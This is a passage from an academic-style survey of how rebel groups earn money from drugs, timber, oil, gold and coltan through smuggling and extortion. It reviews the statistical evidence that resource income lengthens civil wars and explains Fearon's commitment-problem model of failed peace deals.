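| Point of collection | Price per kg of cocaine, or the paste to make it | Levy per kg | Income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer sells paste | $800 | $80 | $10 million |
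| Laboratory sells cocaine | $2,000 | $200 | $25 million |
| Trafficker sells abroad | $6,000 | $600 | $75 million |

A group that taxes only farmers gets $10 million, while one that collects at all three stages gets $110 million. The later stages bring in more money, but there the group must deal with armed traffickers, who are harder to intimidate than farmers.

Prohibition helps rebels profit from the drug trade. Coca farmers cannot ask the police for protection, and if the government sprays their fields from the air, guerrillas who can keep the state away can sell them protection. Prohibition also keeps the government from competing for the revenue. Snyder notes that pressure from the United States made it infeasible for Colombia's government to take a share of the cocaine trade and forced it to fight the traffickers instead.

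Rebels earn money from opium in much the same way. Taliban commanders and veteran fighters returned from the front to collect tax on the crop in May and June, when farmers harvested and packaged it. Unlike a diamond deposit, a poppy field produces new income every year, but farmers have to grow poppies in the open, where the crop is visible from planes.

Rebels can lose their drug income. Lujala and Rustad (2012), in *High-value natural resources*, report that the FARC turned to gold mining after the government had some success in cutting the group's income from drugs and kidnapping.

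### Timber

Rebels can fell trees with chainsaws, but selling the timber is much harder. A hardwood log can weigh several tonnes, so they need a road that lorries can use, machinery to haul logs to it, and a sawmill or port at the other end. This usually means working with a logging company. Timber convoys are also easy to see, and if the route out of the forest runs through government territory, the army can stop the trade with a few checkpoints.

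Rebels on a border can send logs directly into the neighbouring country if its officials keep the crossing open and let buyers treat the wood as legal. The Karen National Union, which fought Burma's government along the Thai border, earned money from timber through both extortion and smuggling. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge sold timber and gems on Asian and European markets, according to *Profiting from Peace*, a book on the control of conflict trade. Timber income that depends on a neighbour is fragile, because the neighbour can cut it off by closing the border.

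Rebels without a friendly border can still earn money from timber inside the country. The People's War Group, a Maoist insurgency in India, extorted money from timber workers and contractors in Odisha. Other groups protect illegal loggers from the police for a share of the profits.

Lujala and Rustad found little systematic evidence that timber production leads to civil war. This can be consistent with the histories of timber-funded rebels, because many peaceful countries have large logging industries and national production figures do not show whether rebels control a road used to transport timber.

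### Oil

Rebels seldom produce oil. Wells need specialist equipment and staff, crude oil is worth little per kilogram, and most of it reaches buyers through pipelines and export terminals that an army can hold or a navy can blockade. Islamic State was an exception, as it seized oil facilities in Iraq and Syria and controlled their production. Theft is more common than production in Nigeria's Niger Delta, where criminal syndicates steal oil and sell it on the black market. *Financing Rebellion* (Daxecker and Prins 2017) mentions this trade as a possible source of money for groups that oppose the state.

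Rebels who extort money from oil companies avoid nearly all of the technical problems of producing oil. A pipeline can run for hundreds of kilometres through country that no army can fully guard. Its owner cannot move it, and a few people with explosives can put it out of action. Colombia's ELN earned its oil income by exploiting this weakness. It needed only a credible threat, because the oil companies still employed the engineers, held the export contracts and bore the commercial risk.

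The company pays only to reduce the chance of an attack. Suppose that an attack costs it $2 million in repairs and lost output, and that the chance of one in any month is 50% if it refuses to pay and 10% if it pays. Payment then saves it an average of

(0.5 − 0.1) × $2 million = $800,000 a month,

which is the most it should be willing to pay. If a rival group or an undisciplined local commander raises the chance of an attack on a paying company to 40%, the figure falls to $200,000. An extortionist therefore earns more if it can restrain its own side.

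If guerrillas dealt with a pipeline operator only once, they could take the money and blow up the pipeline anyway. They have a reason not to if they expect to collect again next month. Offstein (2022), in *An extortionary guerrilla movement*, models the relationship as a series of decisions about whether to pay and whether to attack, with no fixed final round. The arrangement can suit both parties well enough to last for years, so it helps the guerrillas keep an army in the field but does little to help them defeat the government.

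### Gold and coltan

People can dig gold with hand tools, as they can river-bed diamonds, and a small amount of either is worth a great deal. Gold is easier to sell because it needs no expert valuation, and nobody can easily tell where it came from once a refiner has melted it with other gold. Its price passed $4,000 an ounce in October 2025, far above the level assumed in the first table. At that price, $250 million of gold weighs less than two tonnes.

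Coltan is an ore of tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. Diggers can mine it by hand, but it is worth far less per kilogram than gold, so lorries have to carry it to dealers who supply a limited number of smelters. Rebels can tax the diggers at the mine and the traders on the road. The sale is the step most open to outside pressure, because a smelter that supplies electronics firms has a reputation to protect.

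Walsh and colleagues record that the Rally for Congolese Democracy earned income from gold and coltan in Congo between 1998 and 2001, and that M23 did so in 2012. The M23 record is uncertain, because they also cite research that M23 never controlled mining areas and relied on foreign support and crime instead. The two statements may both be true, since a group can tax or smuggle minerals without holding the mine, but they give different impressions of how much the minerals mattered. M23 did later capture the coltan mines around Rubaya, in 2024.

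### How common each method is

The Rebel Contraband Dataset, which Walsh and colleagues introduced in 2018, records whether and how rebel groups earned money from resources between 1990 and 2012. It builds on the Uppsala list of conflicts and has 1,447 entries, each covering one rebel group fighting one government in one year. For each of 26 resources, plus some catch-all categories, coders recorded whether the group earned a significant part of its funds from that resource and by which method.

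The dataset has no separate category for direct extraction, so it counts a group that forces people to mine, or hires miners itself, as extorting. The fourth category is theft.

| Method | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries in Asia | Entries in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 490 | 33.9% | 237 | 69 |
| Extortion | 439 | 30.3% | 221 | 114 |
| Theft | 46 | 3.2% | 0 | 36 |
| Booty futures | 8 | 0.6% | 0 | 6 |

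Conrad and colleagues give contradictory figures in their 2019 article, which uses a smaller sample of 586 entries. The text puts extortion at 38% and smuggling at 29%, but the table reverses these figures. The table is probably right, since smuggling is also more common in the full dataset. In Africa, however, extortion is well ahead of smuggling, as one might expect given that the continent's best-known resource wars involved mines.

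Some groups use more than one method. Rebels used at least one method in 689 entries, so at least 240 must involve both extortion and smuggling (439 + 490 − 689). Groups that extorted therefore also smuggled in at least 55% of cases, compared with at most 25% for groups that did not extort. Walsh and colleagues emphasise that the correlation between the two is fairly low, at 0.31, and many groups specialise. But the overlap makes it harder to separate the effects of smuggling and extortion on a war.

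Opium is the most common resource, at 16% of entries, followed by timber at 12%. Coca and oil each account for about 8%, gold for 7% and river-bed diamonds for only 5%. All drugs together make up about 29%. Diamonds have received attention far out of proportion to these figures, but the figures measure how often rebels use a resource, not how much they earn from it. A year of large diamond sales by UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, counts the same as a year in which a small Indian group extorted tea planters.

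The coders also looked for income estimates, but rebels rarely publish accounts, so in many cases the dataset records only whether a group probably earned more than $5 million from an activity that year. When coders were unsure whether an activity had taken place, they usually left it out, so the true shares may be higher. Two coders worked on each case and settled their differences in a meeting, but Walsh and colleagues did not formally measure how often the coders agreed. As a rough check, the dataset records drug or gem income for all but one of the rebel groups that Fearon had identified as relying on contraband.

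Rebel groups earned money from natural resources in 48% of entries and from other crimes in 53%. The most common source was extortion unrelated to natural resources, such as charging travellers at roadblocks, which appeared in 38% of entries. Rebels may therefore still earn money from roadblocks after a government shuts down a mine.

### When rulers take a share

Lootable wealth sometimes supports governments instead of rebels. To explain why, Snyder models a contest between rulers and private traders, who rank four possible arrangements differently.

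| Who gets the income | Rulers' ranking | Traders' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers alone | 1 | 4 |
| Rulers and traders share it | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody, because rulers stop the trade | 3 | 3 |
| Traders alone | 4 | 1 |

Rulers would prefer to monopolise the trade, but they cannot do so when anyone can dig up the diamonds or when the drug is banned worldwide. They can, however, threaten to stop the trade by closing routes or destroying crops. If traders believe the threat, the two sides agree to share the income, because both prefer that to having none. Rulers can make the deal more attractive by protecting traders from competitors or helping them launder their profits.

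In Sierra Leone, Siaka Stevens made a deal with Lebanese diamond dealers. They had credit and contacts abroad, but as non-citizens they could not run for office and were vulnerable to prosecution. Stevens gave them licences and used a paramilitary force against their competitors. In his first five years, the Lebanese dealers' share of diamond-dealing licences rose from 15% to 78%. In return, they helped finance his government, including its imports of rice and oil.

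The deal broke down as the dealers grew rich enough to hire their own armed men. Stevens had cut the army to about 2,000 soldiers because he feared a coup. His successor, Joseph Momoh, took over in 1985 but did not control the diamond networks. In 1988, official diamond exports were worth $22,000, while the syndicates exported an estimated $250 million. Momoh could not pay the army, and it disintegrated when Revolutionary United Front rebels invaded in 1991 and seized the diamond fields.

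Around 1990, Burma's military government began to offer ethnic and communist rebels control of the drug trade in their areas if they stopped attacking the army. Opium production more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, but most of the large insurgencies stopped fighting. The government then drew the profits into the legal economy. It let people declare money of unexplained origin if they paid a flat 25% tax, which raised an estimated $100 million, and military-run banks took in drug money that had previously gone abroad.

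These cases show that more loot does not always mean more war, but not how often sharing it keeps the peace. A ruler who can credibly threaten to close the diamond trade probably has a fairly strong state, so sharing may be a sign of stability as well as a cause of it. Snyder also cites Botswana, a stable democracy and Africa's leading diamond exporter, but its big mines use heavy machinery to dig diamonds from volcanic pipes, so its diamonds are not lootable by his definition. In Burma, many of the groups that made deals kept their weapons, and large-scale civil war returned after the 2021 military coup.

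## How much longer resource-funded wars last

Civil wars tend to last longer when the income from lootable resources goes to rebels. Estimates range from no difference to wars more than five times as long, largely because researchers measure rebel income differently. Some use the output of the whole country, some use the location of deposits, and some look for evidence that the rebels relied on contraband at any point in the war. The most detailed data record, year by year, whether a group earned money from resources.

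### Deposits in the country and deposits in the war zone

National output is the crudest of these measures. Ross tested it on 90 civil wars under way in 1960 or begun later, using the average value of fuel and diamond production per person during each war. None of his output measures predicted how long a war lasted, even when he separated onshore from offshore fuel and river-bed diamonds from deep-mined ones. But national output does not show which side gets the money. If oil pays for the army and diamonds pay for the rebels, the two could affect the war's length in opposite directions. Humphreys even found that wars were shorter in countries that produced more diamonds.

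Lujala (2010), in *The spoils of nature*, compared the locations of gem, oil and gas deposits with the area of each conflict. Conflicts lasted about twice as long when such deposits lay inside the conflict zone, but whether the country as a whole had deposits made no difference. River-bed diamonds and other gemstones prolonged conflicts, while diamonds from deep mines were only weakly linked to duration. Buhaug, Gates and Lujala (2009), in *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, also found that conflicts lasted substantially longer in regions with valuable minerals.

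Lujala concludes from the contrast between local and national deposits that resources prolong wars mainly through their effect on the rebels. If resources did so by weakening the state or distorting the economy, deposits far from the fighting should prolong wars too.

Income may not explain that effect, however. Oil and gas fields in the conflict zone doubled the length of a conflict whether or not they were in production, and rebels can't steal crude or threaten a pipeline at an untapped field. Lujala suggests that the hope of future revenue could keep rebels fighting, or that they could sell booty futures, which are rights to resources they hope to capture. Such sales are probably too rare to explain much, so the hope of future revenue is more plausible, especially for separatists, who would own the field if they won independence. In Lujala's data, conflicts over secession last more than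 nine years on average, compared with five for conflicts over control of the government.

Producing and untapped oil fields are linked to similar increases in the length of wars, even though untapped fields provide no current income. This suggests either that the prospect of controlling the oil matters more than current income from it, or that oil happens to lie in places where wars last a long time anyway. This argument applies less to gems and drugs, which rebels can sell during the war.

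The conflict zone in a long war may also spread to take in more deposits, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of resources. *Natural resource wars in the shadow of the future* (2018) points to a bias in the opposite direction, because sides that expect a long war avoid fighting in resource-rich areas. Denly, Findley and Hall (2022), in *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, have since mapped many more types of resource within countries on several continents. Their data would allow a broader test of Lujala's finding, although their study is about whether conflict occurs, not how long it lasts.

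### Wars in which rebels relied on contraband

Fearon searched histories of his 128 wars for evidence that rebels relied heavily on producing or trafficking contraband, and found it in 17. He left out the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Tamil Tigers, although some accounts say they earned income from drug trafficking. The table compares the two groups of wars. Ross calculated the averages in the first row.

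| Length in years | Contraband wars | Other wars |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded length | 16.6 | 7.5 |
| Estimated median | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| Estimated mean | 48.2 | 8.8 |
| Estimated median, other factors controlled | 19.8 | 7.7 |

The first row counts wars that were still going only up to the end of the data. The next two rows use a Weibull curve to estimate how long those wars would eventually last. Ten of the 17 contraband wars were unfinished, so their estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The mean of 48.2 years is almost as long as the 55-year period that Fearon studied.

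The last row is the fairest comparison. Besides contraband, Fearon identified four features that went with unusually short or long wars:

- Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions were short.
- So were wars in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.
- Wars in territory separated from the capital by sea or by another country, which were mostly anti-colonial, were also somewhat shorter, though this difference could be due to chance.
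- "Sons of the soil" wars were long. In these, an ethnic minority in an outlying region fights over land with state-backed migrants, or over the profits from local minerals.

The estimated length is 19.8 years for a war with contraband and none of these other features, and 7.7 years for a war with none of the five. The gap is narrower than in the uncontrolled comparison partly because the short wars that follow coups no longer lower the figure for wars without contraband. Contraband multiplied the expected length of a war by 2.56, compared with 3.10 for a sons-of-the-soil conflict.

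The result held in several checks. Fearon added ethnic diversity, income, population, democracy, death rates and a measure of ethnic war to the model one at a time, and the multiple stayed between 2.5 and 2.7. When Ross removed the three longest contraband wars, in Burma, Colombia and India, the effect hardly changed.

Still, Fearon's method makes the result look more certain than it is. He sorted the wars by length, looked for features common among the longest wars or among the shortest, and then tested those features on the same wars. In any list of 128 wars, some features will correlate with length by chance, and testing them on the same list cannot show which ones do. Fearon acknowledged in a footnote that he should have set aside a third or a half of the cases at random to check the patterns he found. Even without this problem, the estimate would be imprecise. Its reported t-statistic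 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 5.0 times the length of other wars.

### How survival alone could produce the gap

Fearon gives each war a single code, which doesn't show how far into the war the rebels took up smuggling. Ross found that rebels began to sell large quantities of contraband four years into the war in Afghanistan, ten years in Angola, 11 in Cambodia and almost 20 in Colombia.

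A hypothetical example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 100 civil wars each have a 10% chance of ending every year, whatever the rebels do. The wars last ten years on average, and about 35 continue beyond their tenth year. Half of the rebel groups in those 35 wars then take up smuggling, which has no effect on how long they fight. A researcher who codes each war once would get these results:

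| Did the rebels ever smuggle? | Wars | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 20 years |
| No | 83 | 7.9 years |

The smugglers' wars are about 2.5 times as long as the others, almost exactly the multiple Fearon found, even though smuggling had no effect on how long they lasted. The gap appears because a war had to last ten years before its rebels could be counted as smugglers.

Fearon's result may not have arisen this way. In Sierra Leone, for example, rebels took diamond fields without first fighting for a decade. But comparing whole wars cannot distinguish a real effect from this kind of selection. Ross adds that contraband became a more common source of funds after about 1980. Wars that began in the 1960s and lasted into the 1990s therefore had many more years to benefit from that change than wars that began then and ended quickly.

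Ross worked out when contraband funding began in Fearon's 17 cases and used the dates to chart the spread of such wars. But his test of duration used Fearon's coding, which gives each war a single code for its whole length. A test of whether the money prolongs wars would have to compare wars of the same age, some with resource income at that point and some without.

### Income counted year by year

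Conrad and colleagues used the yearly records of the Rebel Contraband Dataset to compare conflicts with and without resource income. The data covered 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, each involving one rebel group and one government, and 162 of them ended within the period. Conflicts lasted 2.9 years on average without resource income and 5.7 years with it.

To control for other differences, they used a Cox model, a form of duration analysis that does not assume any particular survival curve. Its central equation is

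h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...).

Here h(t) is the hazard of termination after t years of conflict, and h₀(t) is the hazard for a conflict whose characteristics are all zero. Each x is a characteristic of the conflict, such as the country's population, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. The model can leave h₀(t) unspecified because it compares conflicts of the same age.

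Resource income is coded as 1 if the group had it that year and 0 if it did not. Its coefficient is −0.55, so having it multiplies the hazard by

exp(−0.55) ≈ 0.58.

A conflict with resource income is about 42% less likely to end in a given year than an otherwise similar conflict of the same age without it. The standard error of 0.17 implies a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of roughly 20% to 59%.

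A difference of this size adds up over time. The sample covers 586 years of conflict, 277 with resource income and 309 without. Yearly chances of ending of about 35% without the income and 20% with it would match both the estimated ratio and the total number of endings. If those chances stayed constant, the share of conflicts still going would fall as follows:

| Years since the start | Without resource income | With resource income |
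|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 5 | 12% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% |

Conflicts with resource income would be nearly three times as likely as those without it to still be going after five years, and about eight times as likely after ten.

Conrad and colleagues control for how well a group can obtain arms relative to the government, and conflicts with well-armed rebels end sooner. But buying arms is one of the main ways rebels use resource money, so the model estimates the effect of income apart from the weapons it pays for. If those weapons help end some wars sooner, the total effect of the money on duration is smaller than the 42% estimate.

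Conrad and colleagues also partly provide the separate test that Fearon's study lacked. They used a different list of conflicts and a broader range of resources, and still found that resource-funded wars last longer. Their test is not fully independent, because ten of Fearon's 17 contraband wars were still going in 1999, in the middle of the period they studied.

### Smuggling and extortion

Conrad and colleagues expected smuggling to prolong wars more than extortion because smugglers can move, which helps a rebel group avoid destruction. When government troops and international peacekeepers retook northern Mali in 2013, the jihadist group al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb shifted its smuggling elsewhere. The skills that get goods past border patrols also help fighters evade the army. Rebels who tax a plantation, by contrast, cannot quickly replace it, since coffee and cocoa take years to bear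 fruit.

They tested the two methods separately and then together. The table shows their coefficients as changes in a conflict's chance of ending in a given year.

| Methods in the model | Effect of smuggling | Effect of extortion |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 46% lower | 37% lower |
| Both together | 41% lower | 22% lower, not statistically significant |

Extortion has a weaker effect in the joint model because many groups that extort also smuggle. Suppose that a conflict has an 18% chance of ending each year if the rebels smuggle and a 30% chance if they do not, and that extortion makes no difference. If half of the extorting groups also smuggle, their conflicts have an average chance of 24%. If only a quarter of the other groups smuggle, theirs have an average of 27%. A model that includes only extortion would then show it prolonging wars, even though the difference comes entirely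 from smuggling. A model that includes both methods effectively compares smugglers who extort with smugglers who do not, and does the same for non-smugglers. In this example, it would find that extortion makes no difference in either group.

In the joint model, the estimated effect of extortion shrinks but does not vanish, and its confidence interval runs from a 49% reduction in the chance of a war ending to a 20% increase. The coefficients are −0.53 for smuggling and −0.25 for extortion. The difference of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.28 if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The data provide good evidence that smuggling goes with longer wars, but not that it prolongs them more than extortion does.

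Other results are mixed. Each additional resource that a group smuggled was associated with a 31% lower chance of the conflict ending that year. Each additional resource it extorted was associated with a 15% lower chance, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Controlling for world region strengthened the estimate for smuggling and weakened the one for extortion. But when Conrad and colleagues looked at minerals alone, extortion was associated with longer wars. This fits their theory poorly, because mines are the clearest case of a fixed site that an army can attack.

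### What matching can and cannot fix

Yearly data remove the error in the example of the 100 wars if the coders have the right start dates, but they don't correct for other differences between groups that smuggle and groups that don't. A group that can run a smuggling network may also be good at surviving without one.

Conrad and colleagues responded with a method called matching. They used characteristics such as the country's population and income and the group's military strength to estimate how likely each group was to smuggle in a given year. They then compared smugglers with non-smugglers that had a similar probability of smuggling. The matching also accounted for how long the groups had already survived. Smuggling was still associated with longer wars.

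Matching can correct only for characteristics recorded in the data. Suppose two groups have each fought for six years in poor, populous countries, with similar weapons and support. One operates beside an open border with corrupt guards, and the other operates far from any border. The first can smuggle more easily, but it can also retreat across the border when the army comes. If the dataset omits border access, the two groups look like a good match, and the researcher credits smuggling with an advantage that comes from being able to retreat.

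This problem is serious here because Conrad and colleagues had no good data on where rebels operated. They controlled for the conflict's distance from the capital, which made no difference, but that distance does not measure access to a border. They also describe their results as correlational, although their abstract and conclusion use causal language.

Control of territory could have a similar effect. *Insurgency and Ivory* (Haaß 2020) traces rebels' illicit resource extraction to their control of territory. If groups that hold land are better placed both to extract resources and to survive, extraction and survival will be correlated even if the income has no effect on survival. Conrad and colleagues control for territory, but only with a yes-or-no measure of whether a group held any during the conflict.

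Another argument against the idea that survival leads to smuggling compares smuggling with extortion. If older groups smuggled more simply because they had more time to develop the capacity, they should also extort more, yet only smuggling robustly predicts long wars. This argument is weaker than it looks, because extortion also predicts longer wars when the model leaves out smuggling. A cross-border network may well take longer to build than a protection racket, so survival could also lead to smuggling more than to extortion.

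Mistakes in the data could also create a false link between resource funding and longer wars. Long wars attract more journalists and researchers, so coders are more likely to find evidence of smuggling in them. Because the coders usually left out doubtful cases, some groups in short, obscure conflicts may have had resource income that nobody recorded, and matching cannot correct for such errors either.

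### Floods and earthquakes as a test

A better way to establish cause is to find something that disrupts rebel income for reasons unrelated to the war. Tominaga and Lee (2021), in *When Disasters Hit Civil Wars*, used sudden disasters such as floods, earthquakes and landslides. They combined the Rebel Contraband Dataset with a record of how many people each country's disasters killed, injured or made homeless, and followed 93 conflicts between 1991 and 2011. They counted a group as resilient in any year in which it kept fighting, won or signed a peace agreement, but not if it lost, agreed only to a ceasefire, or became too inactive to remain in the data.

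Severe disasters hurt groups with resource income more than other groups. Among the resource-funded groups, those that relied on extortion, with or without smuggling, were less likely to survive a severe disaster, while those that relied on smuggling were more likely to survive one. Tominaga and Lee attribute this to mobility, since smugglers can switch to another area or product, while a landslide can close a mine that a group extorts. In their data, 60.8% of extorting groups controlled territory, compared with 26% of smuggling groups.

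This is useful evidence for the theory that smuggling helps rebels survive shocks. If extortion income made no difference to a group's survival, losing it in a flood should do little harm. But the comparison is only partly a natural experiment, because rebels choose how to raise money even though they don't choose when an earthquake strikes. Groups that choose smuggling may be better at coping with shocks for other reasons. The disaster figures also cover whole countries, so some of the floods may have hit only government territory.

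The test comparing smuggling with extortion is also small, with 45 conflicts, and it counts peace agreements as resilience, which conflicts with one of the paper's own examples. The Free Aceh Movement, a separatist group in Indonesia that depended on local resources, signed a peace agreement after the 2004 tsunami weakened it. That fits the theory that disasters damage such groups, yet the group would count as resilient. Tominaga and Lee report similar results when they leave peace agreements out of the definition.

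### Why the estimates differ

The studies are easier to compare on the same scale. If the yearly chance of a war ending stays constant, the average length is one divided by that chance, so halving the chance doubles the length. Conrad and colleagues' factor of 0.58 for the yearly chance of an ending therefore corresponds to wars about 1.7 times as long. In Fearon's model, the chance of an ending rises slightly as a war ages, so wars 2.56 times as long correspond to a factor of 2.56 to the power of −1.21, or 0.32. Ross re-estimated Fearon's model and got a coefficient of −1.044, which gives a similar factor of 0.35.

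| Study | Measure of resources | Yearly chance of ending | Length of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | National output of fuel and diamonds | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Lujala | Deposits in the conflict zone | About 50% lower | 2 times as long |
| Fearon | Heavy reliance on contraband at any time | 68% lower | 2.6 times as long |
| Conrad and colleagues | Resource income in that year | 42% lower | 1.7 times as long |

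The last two estimates are both consistent with a true multiple of two. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.0 for Fearon's multiple and from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Conrad and colleagues'.

The two studies also measured resource funding differently, in ways that should make the effect larger in Fearon's. He counted only major reliance on contraband, which he found in 13% of wars, while Conrad and colleagues found significant resource income in 47% of their conflict-years. Groups that live almost entirely off cocaine or diamonds should benefit more than groups that get only part of their money from timber. Fearon also coded each war only once, which exaggerates the gap if rebels took up contraband late.

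The period studied also affects the estimates. Conrad and colleagues' data begin in 1990, when many rebels had just lost foreign sponsors. During the Cold War, a group without diamonds might have received money and weapons from a superpower instead, which would have reduced the difference in length between wars with and without resource income. The effect should therefore be larger in the later data, yet Conrad and colleagues' estimate is smaller than Fearon's, probably in part because rebels in Fearon's wars turned to contraband late.

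The two studies also use different rules for when a war ends. Conrad and colleagues follow the Uppsala data, in which a conflict ends when a year has fewer than 25 battle deaths, while Fearon does not count a lull alone as an ending. Suppose two rebel groups each fight for ten years. One has diamond money and causes 30 deaths every year, so the data show one ten-year conflict. The other is poorer and alternates between 30 deaths one year and 20 the next, so the data show five one-year conflicts. The disputes last equally long, and money has affected only how steadily the rebels fight. Conrad and colleagues found that resource income made conflicts less likely to end through a drop below 25 deaths in particular, so part of the effect they found may reflect steadier fighting rather than longer disputes.

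Conrad and colleagues' count of 195 conflicts may also overstate the amount of evidence. *Strategic rebels* argues that groups fighting in the same war have reasons to stay mobilised until it ends, because a group that disbands early loses its power to negotiate or to spoil a deal. One well-funded group could therefore prolong the conflicts of several others. Conrad and colleagues' main results held when they allowed for links between groups in the same country in their margins of error, but that adjustment does not show which group's income kept the others fighting.

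### How much of the difference the money causes

Wars in which rebels earn money from resources last roughly twice as long as comparable wars in which they do not. Several kinds of data support a difference of about this size, though none gives a precise estimate. The income itself probably has a smaller effect. Long wars give rebels more time to start earning money from resources, safe terrain can help rebels survive whether or not they have this income, and long wars are better reported. All three would exaggerate the difference.

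Resource funding probably lengthens wars to some extent. Conrad and colleagues compare conflicts of the same age and code resource income by year, so their results are hard to explain by rebels turning to resources late in a war. The disaster study suggests that losing resource income makes some groups less likely to survive. *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2004) found that wars became shorter when the prices of a country's commodity exports fell, as one would expect if rebels needed the money. The evidence is weakest for oil, because untapped fields appear to prolong wars as much as producing ones.

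The effect probably also varies with the strength of the rebel group. *Fueling rebellion* (Prins, Phayal and Daxecker 2019) studied piracy, which is not a natural resource but is useful to study because the income more clearly goes to rebels than to the state. It found that piracy shortened conflicts when weaker groups used it and prolonged them otherwise, contrary to the common expectation that extra money prolongs a war most when it goes to the weaker side. An average across all rebel groups, such as the 42% reduction in the chance of a war ending, may therefore combine wars that the money prolonged with wars that it shortened.

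## Why resource income makes peace agreements harder to keep

Civil war destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided between them. Collier and Hoeffler (2006), in *Civil War*, estimate that a typical seven-year war leaves a country's economy 15% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The economy takes about 21 years from the start of the war to catch up, and the income lost over that time equals 105% of one year's prewar output. Extra military spending adds another 18%.

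A government that could avoid losses on this scale should be able to offer rebels more than they earn from diamonds or coca, so resource income alone does not explain why a war continues. Overconfidence on both sides could prolong a war for a while, but Fearon doubts that two armies can misjudge each other for long when the war looks much the same from year to year, as Sri Lanka's did. He argues instead that two well-informed sides can fail to reach a deal they both prefer to fighting because of a commitment problem, in which the government cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later.

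### Fearon's model

The model has two players, a central government and the leaders of a region who may rebel. Each period, which can be thought of as a year, goes as follows:

1. Chance determines whether the government is strong or weak. A recession, a coup or the loss of foreign aid can weaken it.
2. The government decides how much of the region's revenue and political power to keep and how much to leave to the regional leaders.
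3. If the government is strong, the year ends there. If it is weak, the regional leaders can accept their share or start a war.
4. In each year of war, the rebels may win and govern the region for good, the government may win and restore peace on its own terms, or neither may win. After a stalemate, the war continues unless one side gives up.

Full control of the region is worth 1 a year. During a war, each side gets its net wartime income, which is what it earns from the region minus what it spends on fighting. Smuggling and extortion raise the rebels' net income. Fearon assumes that the two net incomes add up to less than 1, so war always wastes something and some division of the region would leave both sides better off.

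A weak government would promise the region a large share of the resource income to avoid a war. Once it recovers, it can take that share back, and the regional leaders can punish it only by rebelling the next time it is weak, which may be many years away. If they expect it to break its promise, they may do better to fight while it is still weak.

Fearon shows that no peaceful arrangement can last if

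δG + R > 1 / (1 − δ).

Here δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year. G is what the government can expect, from the start of a peaceful year, if it always takes everything and fights whenever the region rebels. R is what the rebels can expect from a war that starts while the government is weak. The right-hand side is the value of controlling the whole region forever. A deal fails when the two sides' alternatives to it are together worth more than the region.

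This is consistent with the assumption that war is wasteful, because the two sides' alternatives to a deal arise at different times. The government is tempted to seize everything when it is strong, and the rebels are tempted to fight when the government is weak. A lasting deal has to satisfy each side when its alternative is best.

The rebels' wartime income enters the condition through R. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that δ is 0.9, so permanent control of the region is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The government has a 10% chance of being weak in any peaceful year. In a year of war, each side has a 5% chance of winning, so wars last ten years on average. The government's net wartime income is zero, and the rebels' is k. Solving Fearon's equations with these numbers gives

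R = 5.93 × (k + 0.45).

The 0.45 comes from the chance of winning, and k is multiplied by almost six because the rebels can expect to collect the income for years. When the government is strong, seizing the region is worth 1 to it this year plus 0.9 × 5.93 in later years, or 6.34 in total. The table shows what each side would need from a deal with a fixed split.

| | Rebels break even during war (k = 0) | Rebels earn half the region's value (k = 0.5) |
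|---|---|---|
| Region's minimum share | 27% | 56% |
| Government's minimum share | 63% | 63% |
| Total | 90% | 120% |

In the first case, the government could keep 70% and leave the region 30%, and neither side would ever gain by breaking the deal. In the second case, no fixed split works. A deal that gives the region more whenever the government is weak can last with wartime incomes up to about 0.34, but no arrangement lasts at 0.5.

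In the second case, both sides would still gain from a deal in the middle of the war. If the region got 70% permanently, the rebels would receive 7, compared with 5.63 from fighting on, and the government would receive 3 instead of 1.40. But once the government recovered its strength, it would get 6.34 by breaking the deal and only 3 by keeping it. The rebels can foresee this, so they keep fighting.

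Resource income obstructs peace even though the rebels would prefer a good deal to the war. The more they earn by fighting, the more the government has to give them in a settlement, and the more it stands to gain by later taking those concessions back. Income spent on weapons has the same effect, because rebels with a better chance of victory also demand more in a settlement. In an extreme case, both sides make a net profit during the war and keep fighting even though neither has any chance of winning.

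In Fearon's model, wartime income determines whether a deal is possible, but when no deal is possible, the war's expected length depends only on each side's chances of winning. To explain why wars funded by contraband last longer, Fearon also assumes that unexpected events during a war are more likely to close the gap between what the two sides need when that gap is smaller. He presents the whole account as a conjecture that fits the record, and his statistics on the length of wars do not test it directly. The model also leaves out the government's own fear that rebels will use their autonomy to demand more.

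### Deals over the capital

Rebels who want to govern the whole country face a harder version of the problem, because they would have to share ministries and an army with their enemies. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, model power-sharing as a gamble that soon ends with one side in full control and able to kill or imprison the other. Both sides are willing to take that gamble only if

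2c ≥ pd + e(1 − pδ).

In this condition, c is what a year of fighting costs each side, p is the chance that the year ends in stalemate, d is the yearly loss from being at the winner's mercy, and e is what it costs the winner to eliminate the loser. One attraction of a long stalemate is that neither side is destroyed while it lasts. It is more attractive when fighting costs less, and smuggling income offsets the cost for the rebels.

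Fearon and Laitin classified how 119 civil conflicts ended and found that power-sharing was rare in wars over the central government. It was somewhat more common in separatist wars, where it took the form of regional autonomy. This agrees with the model, although they assumed from the outset that power-sharing would collapse. A less pessimistic model would allow some coalitions to survive.

Peace also weakens rebels more than governments. Collier and Hoeffler point out that a state keeps its army in peacetime, while a rebel army gradually falls apart for lack of money and career prospects. Fearon asks why rebels could not keep their guns under an agreement, as many groups did under Burma's ceasefires. Keeping their guns protects rebels from betrayal, but it also leaves them able to return to war.

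### Investment, business or mistake

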